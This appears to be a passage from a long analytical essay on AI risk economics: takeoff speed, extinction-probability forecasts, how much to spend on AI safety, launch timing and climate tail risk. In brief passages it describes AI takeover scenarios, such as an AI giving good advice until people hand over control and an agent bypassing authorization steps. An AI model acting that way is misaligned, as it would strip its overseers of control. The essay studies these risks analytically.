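Every term contains *C*, so a brilliant system that can't act on the world or communicate has no effect. The last term contains only *C*, so a stupid system with a great deal of control can still do enormous damage.

To find out how much intelligence speeds up discovery, Luuk imagines an agent that tests one hypothesis at a time. A share *r* of the available hypotheses would lead to progress. With probability *β*, which stands for its intelligence, the agent picks the best one. Otherwise it picks at random. The chance that its next test succeeds is therefore

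*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*

If half of the hypotheses are good, a smarter agent with a *β* of 0.9 makes progress 1.7 times as fast as one with a *β* of 0.1. It is 4.8 times as fast if one in ten is good, and 8.3 times as fast if one in a hundred is. However difficult the subject, it can never be more than nine times as fast, which is the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1.

Intelligence also doesn't shorten the tests themselves. In one simulation, an agent that always chose the best hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, as it might in a digital field. The same agent needed 902 units when each test took 100, as in a physical field.

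The gap between 9.4 and 902 comes mostly from Luuk's starting assumption that the physical tests are 100 times slower. The model also leaves out some ways intelligence saves time in a laboratory. A clever agent could run a thousand experiments at once, design each one to settle several questions, or replace some of them with calculations. Nobody has measured the *β* of a human scientist, and if it were 0.009 instead of 0.1, the ceiling would be 100.

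Even if the argument is right, it rules out at most a fast takeoff, which Luuk defines as one lasting between minutes and a couple of weeks. Bostrom and the early Yudkowsky thought such a takeoff possible. Months count as slow, so the argument does not rule out the one-year takeoff in *AI 2027*. Luuk also describes two routes to a rapid catastrophe that need no new physical discovery. A dangerous system may already exist behind a weak barrier, or everything decisive may be digital. *AI 2027* adds a third, in which Agent-5 gives good advice until people hand over control.

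In Luuk's most useful result, adding ten slow authorization steps to the digital simulation cut the smarter agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because an agent that wastes little time on bad ideas spends most of its time waiting for approval. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to withhold power from AI, provided that the agent can't bypass the authorization steps and that its owners don't remove them to get ahead of competitors.

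### Where trials are quick

Luuk concedes that the limit is much weaker in purely digital fields. AI research is almost purely digital, though a shortage of computing power for experiments can slow it, as it does in *AI 2027*. A company can ease that shortage by buying more chips or learning more from each experiment, whereas a drug trial that has to follow a human pregnancy must last as long as the pregnancy does.

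Testing an idea is even easier in mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that a computer-checkable version was ready the next day. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

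These results count against part of the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor attributed AI's superiority in chess to fast calculation, but speed alone is a poor explanation for proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. Alpöge's account fits their view better in one respect, because he and Claude worked together, with Alpöge guiding the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end.

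The proofs provide little evidence about how fast hospitals or factories will change. Their relevance to takeoff depends on how much of AI research resembles mathematics. Much of the coding does, but the rejected papers are better evidence about research taste, which doesn't resemble mathematics.

### Why extinction probabilities lack a foundation

Better evidence about speed would not settle how likely a catastrophe is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider how a forecaster might justify a probability estimate to a sceptic and conclude that every method fails.

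Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents. Extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons, but none of these bears on whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to large ones. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers compare AI's computations with the brain's to estimate when AI will match humans, but this rests on much shakier assumptions and doesn't address loss of control.

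The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment, which a forecaster could defend with a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and that ordinary scoring can hardly detect someone who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. The first reports it accurately, while the second never gives a figure below 1% and so reports a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored higher on a standard logarithmic rule.

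That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A forecasting organization could therefore test people on rare events with far fewer questions than the example suggests, though it still couldn't test them on extinction.

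Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule also pushes estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. These are reasons to suspect a bias, but they don't show how large it is.

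The final objection in "AI as Normal Technology" is about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may build has to be able to explain why, and reasonable people don't have to accept a forecaster's hunch as an explanation. This objection is persuasive against measures that take away someone's freedom, but it has little bearing on hiring more experts to test AI systems.

### The estimates side by side

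The best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view comes from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament. Over several months, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade one another, with money on offer for success. Few people changed their minds. The superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the experts' was 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that a high estimate among the experts was at least 100 times a low one among the superforecasters. This compares opposite ends of the two groups. The medians were only about eight times apart, but that is still a large gap after months of argument.

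Recent estimates from people close to the leading companies are higher. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports the estimate of Paul Christiano, who argued for a slower takeoff in 2018 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He gave it as a private citizen in an interview, where he also called for a pause in some research. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave an estimate in September, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*.

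| Source | Date | Estimate | Outcome and period | Condition or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Median 0.38%; a quarter gave 1% or more | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | None |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Median 3%; the middle half ran from 0.25% to 12% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | None |
| Lifland | 2022 | 60% | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | Only if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2030 |
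| Hubinger | September 2026 | Above 10% | Extinction within a decade | He considers current models low-risk |
| Christiano | November 2026 | About 10% | AI takeover within a year | Significantly higher if companies race ahead without precautions |

These figures are for different outcomes and very different periods. People could survive a takeover, so extinction should be less likely than takeover over the same period. Spread evenly, the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.005% a year, roughly 1/2,000 of Christiano's figure for the coming year. But an even spread misrepresents their forecast if they expected most of the danger to come late in the century.

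Christiano's estimate is easier to examine because he also gave a chance of superintelligence within a year, perhaps one in three unless the industry slows down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, the two figures imply a chance of about 30% that superintelligence, once built, would take over. A sceptic can therefore dispute one part without rejecting the other. For example, someone who accepted the 30% but put the chance of superintelligence within a year at 3% would estimate the takeover risk at about 1%.

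The evidence that persuaded Christiano was mostly about how soon powerful AI will arrive. He cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, and METR's study of Anthropic. Both are good reasons to expect powerful AI sooner, but neither is much evidence about whether it would turn against people, so the 30% estimate still rests on arguments about training and goals.

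The same distinction helps in interpreting the tournament's risk estimates. Todd's comparison showed that superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress, so their low estimates may have depended on a timeline that now looks too long. If so, that is a reason to raise the estimates, but the size of the increase depends on what the forecasters thought a superintelligence would do.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found a similar pattern in public debate. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. They seldom disagreed about present facts, and values mattered less than in the debate over AI companions. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman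 Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence can bear on both questions, though the tournament suggests it may persuade onlookers sooner than the people arguing.

### Is "low-probability" the right label?

Policymakers often classify AI takeover as a low-probability, high-impact risk, which implicitly sides with the superforecasters, whose median estimate fits that label. Christiano's and Hubinger's estimates are too high for it, since no government would call a 10% chance of losing power within a year low. The label also doesn't fit the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median was 5% or 10% depending on the wording.

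In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" only if it may turn out to be zero once people know more. Their example is an asteroid that, in early 2025, seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements could settle whether it was already on course to hit. They contrast this with nuclear war, where no amount of observation today will reveal what leaders decide in ten years.

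I think "speculative" is more accurate than "low-probability", because the uncertainty is over whether the arguments about misaligned goals are correct. This uncertainty also makes research more valuable, since a study that showed those arguments to be wrong could remove most of the worry. But it doesn't justify waiting, because a government may have to start on a safeguard with a long lead time while the risk is still speculative. The AI Futures Project also objects to treating speculative risks as a separate, low-priority category.

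The comparison with the asteroid is too comforting in one respect, because astronomers knew when they would get better measurements, while nobody knows when alignment researchers will establish whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. The danger also depends partly on what companies choose to build.

### What a refusal to estimate implies

Critics reply that a decision still implies a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster causing $10 trillion in damage. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the measure is worth paying for if the chance of disaster is above 0.02%. A minister who rejects it because the probability is unknown is acting as if the probability were below 0.02%.

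This reply is right about the minister, but it proves less than its supporters sometimes want. Rejecting the measure implies only an upper limit on the minister's estimate of the risk, and a minister might also have rejected it because it wouldn't work or because it infringed people's rights. Having to decide also doesn't make a poor estimate more reliable. If informed people's estimates range from 0.01% to 10%, it is useful to know that most of them would justify this measure, while only an estimate above 20% would justify one costing a thousand times as much.

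Narayanan and Kapoor make probability judgments of their own. They call their forecast the median outcome, but tail risk concerns outcomes far from the median. They also write that nonproliferation measures, with few exceptions, make AI risks worse in the long run. There are no past frequencies to base that claim on either. It may well be true, but it needs the same scrutiny as a claim that the measures would help.

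*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later explanation of the original essay, warns policymakers against the "false comfort of prediction" and recommends being able to react quickly. That is good advice for harms that appear gradually and can be reversed. But a government would need some idea of the probability of a takeover before there was anything to react to.

The two camps have agreed more readily on policy measures than on numerical estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor met three members of the *AI 2027* team, with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini as go-between, and they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk in November 2025. They agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. They wanted independent audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government,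 and they thought a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Both sides also accepted that AI would stop being a normal technology if systems that could do virtually everything as well as top humans arrived within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect that to happen, but they conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself.

They also agreed that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, and that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". Mathematics may not count as science in the sense they meant, and the Riemann proof was not fully independent because Alpöge provided guidance. Even so, the results of late 2026 came more than two years before that date and are much closer to independent discovery than either camp expected.

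## Charles Jones's calculation of what to spend on AI risk

Leaders who agree that audits and expert staff are worthwhile still have to decide how much to spend on them. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones treated this as an ordinary budget problem. He assumed that companies will build advanced AI anyway, and asked how much of their income people alive today would want to spend on making it safer.

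### The price of a 1% risk of death

Jones started with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Americans responded by limiting their economic activity, giving up nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large as the risk from Covid. Jones concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, adds that the deaths from Covid were visible, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what spending would achieve.

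Jones uses the value of a statistical life to turn the comparison into an amount. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that economists estimate such figures by asking people what they would pay, or by observing how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, and Jones uses $10 million.

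At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but it protects decades of remaining life. Spread over ten years, it is $10,000 a year, or about 12% of GDP, and over twenty years it is about 6%. These figures assume that the money removes the whole risk. The method is also less reliable here, because a 1% risk is a hundred times larger than the 1-in-10,000 risk in the example, and people find each further sacrifice harder to bear.

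### The model and the condition for spending

Jones's model allows for this. A single household stands for the whole country. It divides its income *y* between consumption *c* and safety *x*, and after *T* years it faces one danger that kills everyone with probability *δ*(*x*). The household chooses *x* to maximize

*u*(*c*) + [1 − *δ*(*x*)] × *β* × *V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction it gets from consumption, *V* is the value of the life it will have if it survives, and *β* discounts that value by 1% for each year of waiting. The household should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much satisfaction as it brings in safety:

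*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *V*

The left side is the satisfaction that one more dollar of consumption would give. On the right, −*δ*′(*x*) is the fall in risk that one more dollar of safety spending brings. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the same condition becomes

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *η* is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, and *v* is the value of remaining life divided by a year's consumption. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so *v* is about 180. With a deliberately low *η* of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right side is 1.8%.

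For a fuller answer, Jones needed to say how spending reduces risk. His formula is equivalent to

*δ* = *δ*₀ × [1 − *φ* + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)^(*sT*)]

The exponent *sT* is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The table explains the other symbols and gives the ranges from which Jones drew values for 10 million simulations.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *δ*₀ | Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0% to 2% |
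| *φ* | Share of that risk that money could ever remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| *ξ* | Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| *T* | Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| *v* | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |

Jones models the satisfaction from consumption *c* as *u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*θ*)/(1 − *θ*). The constant *ū* sets how good it is to be alive at all, and *θ* sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Jones sets *θ* at 2, so halving consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable.

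| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP to spend each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
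| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

When spending is highly effective, the best share of GDP to spend is slightly lower, because reducing the risk takes less money. The best share averaged 8.1% across the simulations. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of them and zero in a third, mostly where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an article for Stanford's business school, Dave Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

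### The same inputs support much less spending

These percentages are too high for the inputs that produced them. At the baseline values, half of a 1% risk can be removed, and spending a full year's GDP, or $85,000 a person, removes half of that. This reduction of a quarter of a percentage point is worth $25,000 a person at $10 million a life. Smaller sums don't break even either. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs $8,500 a person and removes about 0.03 percentage points of risk, worth roughly $3,350. Yet the March 2025 version of the paper recommends spending almost 16% of GDP in each of the ten years.

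The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The equation counts the household's cost for one year of spending but the safety that *T* years of spending would buy. When *T* is ten, counting the cost of every year changes the best share exactly as much as dividing the risk by ten would. With that correction, 15.8% is the best share for a 10% risk instead of a 1% risk, and 8.3% is the best share for a 5% risk. Below a risk of about 2.4%, the best share is zero. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are too high as well.

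Jones's conclusion therefore depends much more on the probability of disaster than he suggests. Someone who expects a 5% or 10% chance of extinction within a decade should still want to spend 8% to 16% of GDP a year, far more than any government does. Someone who agrees with the superforecasters, whose median estimate was 0.38% for the rest of the century, should want to spend nothing if money is only as effective as Jones assumes.

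The timeline enters the calculation through *T*, and it matters more after the correction. For a 10% risk, the best share is about 28% of GDP a year if the danger is five years away, 16% if ten and 6% if twenty. A short timeline raises the best level of yearly spending because people have fewer years in which to do the work. But Jones keeps *ξ* the same whatever the timeline, which assumes that money buys as much safety when it is spent in a hurry. That isn't true of safeguards with long lead times, so the best amount might be lower if powerful AI arrives in 2027 than if it is ten years away.

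### How much safety does a dollar buy?

The least-known input is the effectiveness of spending, which *φ* and *ξ* describe. There are surveys, however poor, on the probability of extinction, but nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces it. A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* points out that many people trying to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. If these accusations are right, some spending increases the risk, a possibility that Jones's ranges leave out.

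A related difficulty, Lashkari argues, is that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also change how companies develop AI, so a government cannot buy safety separately while everything else stays the same. For example, a rule that delays a model may cost the economy a great deal even if the government spends little on it.

Under Jones's formula, the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the hundredth billion. In practice, the first billion might pay for obvious measures that nobody has funded, such as enough staff to test new models. A small programme could then be worthwhile even where his formula gives an optimal budget of zero.

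### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley start with measures and ask whether each passes the test that the American government already applies to road safety and pollution. They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. From Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over a century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, they calculate a risk of about 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

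Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, each with at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in the catastrophe, this saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. With their best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, and less cautious values for life and discounting, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

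The calculation doesn't rely on the value of future generations, and about 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley see this as a political advantage. Some philosophers argue that extinction would be overwhelmingly bad because it would prevent vast numbers of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument "overshoots" because it could justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people today for a tiny reduction in risk. Voters would reject such a policy, but they already accept cost-benefit analysis.

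But more than nine tenths of the package's itemized costs are for vaccines, protective equipment and a network for detecting new pathogens, while at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The pandemic measures would pay for themselves even if they only prevented outbreaks like Covid-19, so their value is weak evidence for spending on AI. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion for AI would break even if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but at the effectiveness Jones assumes, the money would achieve less than a tenth of it. The whole package is more than twenty times as effective per dollar as spending in Jones's baseline, but neither effectiveness figure comes from a measurement.

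Governments also may not value survival the way either calculation assumes. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest much more, but tests his method against American spending on deflecting asteroids. She finds that this spending implies a value of only about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's benchmark. People may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or find such small probabilities hard to judge. Each country also has a reason to let others pay, since everyone benefits when one country prevents extinction. Jones sees the same problem among AI companies and suggests a tax on AI chips to fund safety research.

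### Bostrom's case for an earlier launch

All these calculations treat AI as a danger to reduce and leave out what people would lose by waiting for it. In an earlier model, Jones found that fairly large risks of extinction could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer. *The AI Dilemma* extends that model and finds that the case for accepting high risks is weaker when the economy can also grow without advanced AI.

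Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive. He compares it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligent medicine would keep everyone's annual risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If *p* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching now lengthens the average life when

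(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *p* below 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting can be better than either launching now or never launching if safety research lowers *p* over time, as these results from Bostrom's simplest timing model show.

| Fall in the remaining risk each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
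|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

People with 40 years left to live have about a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year. Suppose the launch carries a 20% risk and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also reduces survival by two points. These effects almost cancel, so the best wait is short. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years, which lowers the risk to about 19%.

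Bostrom's result depends on counting only people alive today, and on superintelligence giving them far longer lives. Counting ordinary deaths can reverse the advice to delay. McAleese guessed that a year of research cuts a 50% risk by one percentage point, and found delay much safer. But a year of waiting also loses 1.25 points through ordinary deaths, so the same guess favors launching immediately if only people alive today count. Most people also care whether humanity continues after they die, but Bostrom leaves future generations for later work.

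More detailed versions of the model favor moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it. Safety research should go fastest during the pause, because researchers can then study the real system. Bostrom warns that pauses can backfire, for example by driving the work into secret military programs, and he doesn't claim that his models settle policy. His plan also requires someone who can enforce the pause when competition is most intense, which is when OpenBrain's leaders refuse to stop in *AI 2027*.

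Other assumptions about what people value lead to the opposite advice. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model a planner acting for all of humanity, who would often prefer never to build such AI if the extinction risk can't be brought to zero. This result depends on a limit to how much satisfaction people can get from growing wealth; without that limit, enough prosperity can outweigh the risk. Bostrom's models give older people more reason to hurry, but in *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

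### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Economic growth may also get humanity through a dangerous period sooner. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) begins with what Bostrom calls state risks, such as nuclear war. If a stage of technology carries a 0.2% annual risk of catastrophe and lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 10%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 5%. Stopping progress would be worst, because the 0.2% annual risk would continue until a catastrophe happened.

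Wealth strengthens this effect. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they are willing to give up more for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the decline come sooner.

The argument changes for step risks, where developing a technology is itself dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the annual danger as *g*^*ζ* × *f*, where *g* is the speed of progress, *f* is how dangerous the current discoveries are, and *ζ* is how sharply danger rises with speed. Doubling the speed halves the time each discovery takes but multiplies the annual danger by 2^*ζ*. If *ζ* is 1, the total risk stays the same. If *ζ* is 2, it doubles, unless a richer society spends enough extra on safety.

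Much of the case for slowing AI is a claim that *ζ* is above 1. When Agent-4 makes a year's progress in a week, its supervisors have less time to check each step. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show that acceleration can raise the total risk when safety policy improves over time regardless of how technology changes. An example is a law that takes three years to pass however fast AI is advancing.

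Trammell and Aschenbrenner's favorable result also applies to what the 2024 version of their paper calls "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which no field gets ahead of the others, but AI companies are speeding up one field. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* discusses a more selective policy, differential technological development, or slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. In the newest version of their paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against halting progress in general, but it doesn't show that AI should advance as fast as it can.

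### Thorstad's objection and the time of perils

Trammell and Aschenbrenner think humanity is in a "time of perils", in which risk is unusually high and will later fall. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this and argues that if risk stays high, preventing one catastrophe is worth much less than it seems.

Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century. It would then survive four more centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk would raise that average by only one century, to five, because the same danger returns in the next. But if the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, eliminating this century's 20% risk would raise the average from 800 centuries to 1,000. Astronomical estimates of what humanity gains by surviving this century therefore depend on the risk falling and staying low.

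The usual reply is that existential risk will fall, either because richer societies buy more safety or because an aligned superintelligence would protect against other dangers. According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers the first reason, known as the Kuznets curve, the best argument for a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but later falls. He objects that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model tied existential risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology. The newer model ties risk to technology, which answers part of the objection, but the risk still falls only if governments respond well or defenses eventually outpace new dangers.

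Thorstad's argument has little force against Jones or against Shulman and Thornley, because they count people who are already alive. Someone who avoids death in the next decade gains most of a normal lifetime even if humanity faces another 20% risk in the following century.

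## Climate tail risk and the limits of expected value

Jones, Shulman and Thornley rely on expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. Climate economists had already argued about whether this method works for catastrophes whose probability nobody can measure. Martin Weitzman of Harvard proved that under some conditions the expected loss has no upper limit, so any amount of spending on prevention would seem justified. William Nordhaus of Yale, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied that those conditions rarely hold.

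### Thin and fat tails

Much of their dispute concerned climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of 3°C and could not exclude values well above 4.5°C. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted a normal distribution and a Pareto distribution to this evidence. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The normal distribution has a thin tail because the probability of more extreme warming falls faster than exponentially, while the Pareto distribution has a fat tail because that probability falls only as a power of the temperature.

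| Warming of at least | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 8°C | 0.03% | 2.7% |
| 10°C | 0.00007% | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 0.00000003% | 0.8% |

(Weitzman's published table has 0.3% for the thin tail at 8°C, but the curve he used gives 0.03%.)

At 10°C, the two probabilities differ by a factor of 20,000. Measurements can't show which is right, because the curves differ most at temperatures that nobody has observed. The last time the Earth was about 10°C warmer was more than 30 million years ago, when palm trees and alligators lived near the North Pole. Weitzman cites an estimate that at 11 or 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours in the heat would be fatal.

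### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people today would give up so that people about two centuries from now could be sure of one more unit of consumption. If *C* is future consumption as a multiple of today's, the answer is

*E*[*M*] = *β* × *E*[*C*^(−*η*)]

*E* is the probability-weighted average over all possible futures, and *β* discounts the future. Risk aversion is *η*, which Jones called *θ* and set at 2. At that value, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves, so its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The average stays finite only if the probabilities of very low consumption shrink fast enough to offset this growth.

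As a made-up example of how the tail determines the result, suppose the chance that consumption halves *n* times is 1 in 10^(*n*²) with a thin tail and 1 in 10*n*⁴ with a fat one.

| Halvings | Value of an extra dollar | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: probability × value | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10% | 0.4 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.01% | 0.0016 | 0.6% | 0.1 |
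| 3 | 64 | 1 in a billion | 0.00000006 | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1 million | 1 in 10^100 | 10^(−94) | 0.001% | 10 |
| 20 | 1 trillion | 1 in 10^400 | 10^(−388) | 0.00006% | 690,000 |

With the thin tail, an economist can ignore every row after the first. With the fat tail, the total is about 0.6 after three halvings, 18 after ten and almost a million after twenty, so the answer depends on where the economist stops adding cases.

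Weitzman also argued that fat tails should be expected because nobody knows how wide the true distribution is. Even if it is normal, a limited number of observations can't rule out that it is very wide, and averaging over all the possible widths produces a fat-tailed distribution. More data makes the tail thinner, but extreme disasters are so rare that no realistic amount of data removes the problem.

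To keep the answer finite, Weitzman set a lowest level of consumption, which stands for death. It depends on *λ*, the value of avoiding death as a multiple of yearly consumption. For one person, *λ* is about 100. For civilization as a whole it is presumably much larger, but nobody knows how large. The dismal theorem is that, however much data people have collected,

*E*[*M* | *λ*] → ∞ as *λ* → ∞

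In one of Weitzman's examples, people face a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life on Earth. If *λ* is 1,000 and *η* is 2, they should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to avoid it. If *λ* is 100, the same calculation gives 33%.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2009) objected in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He explained those conditions in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), using the example of a planner deciding how far from a fault line people may build. Suppose the planner chooses 100 meters after considering earthquakes that happen once a century. If rarer earthquakes hardly change that figure, the planner can safely ignore them. The dismal theorem describes the opposite case, in which the distance rises to 200, 400 and then 1,000 meters as the planner considers ever rarer earthquakes,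 and no distance is ever the right one.

A fat tail is not enough to produce this result. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction *c* of its normal level shrinks in proportion to *c*^*a*. The expected value of an extra dollar is then finite as long as *a* is larger than *η*, which economists often set at about 2. Nordhaus estimated *a* from economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimate was 4.2 for declines of more than about 15% and 2.4 for declines of more than 70%, and he concluded that the tail was too thin for the theorem to apply.

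The margin is narrower than Nordhaus suggests. He puts these estimates into a condition written for a different exponent, which makes the risk aversion needed for an infinite result look one unit higher than it is. The figure of 2.4 also has a standard error of 0.75, so it is not clearly above 2. And a collapsing planet would have no neighbors to send it food and aid, as a collapsing country can.

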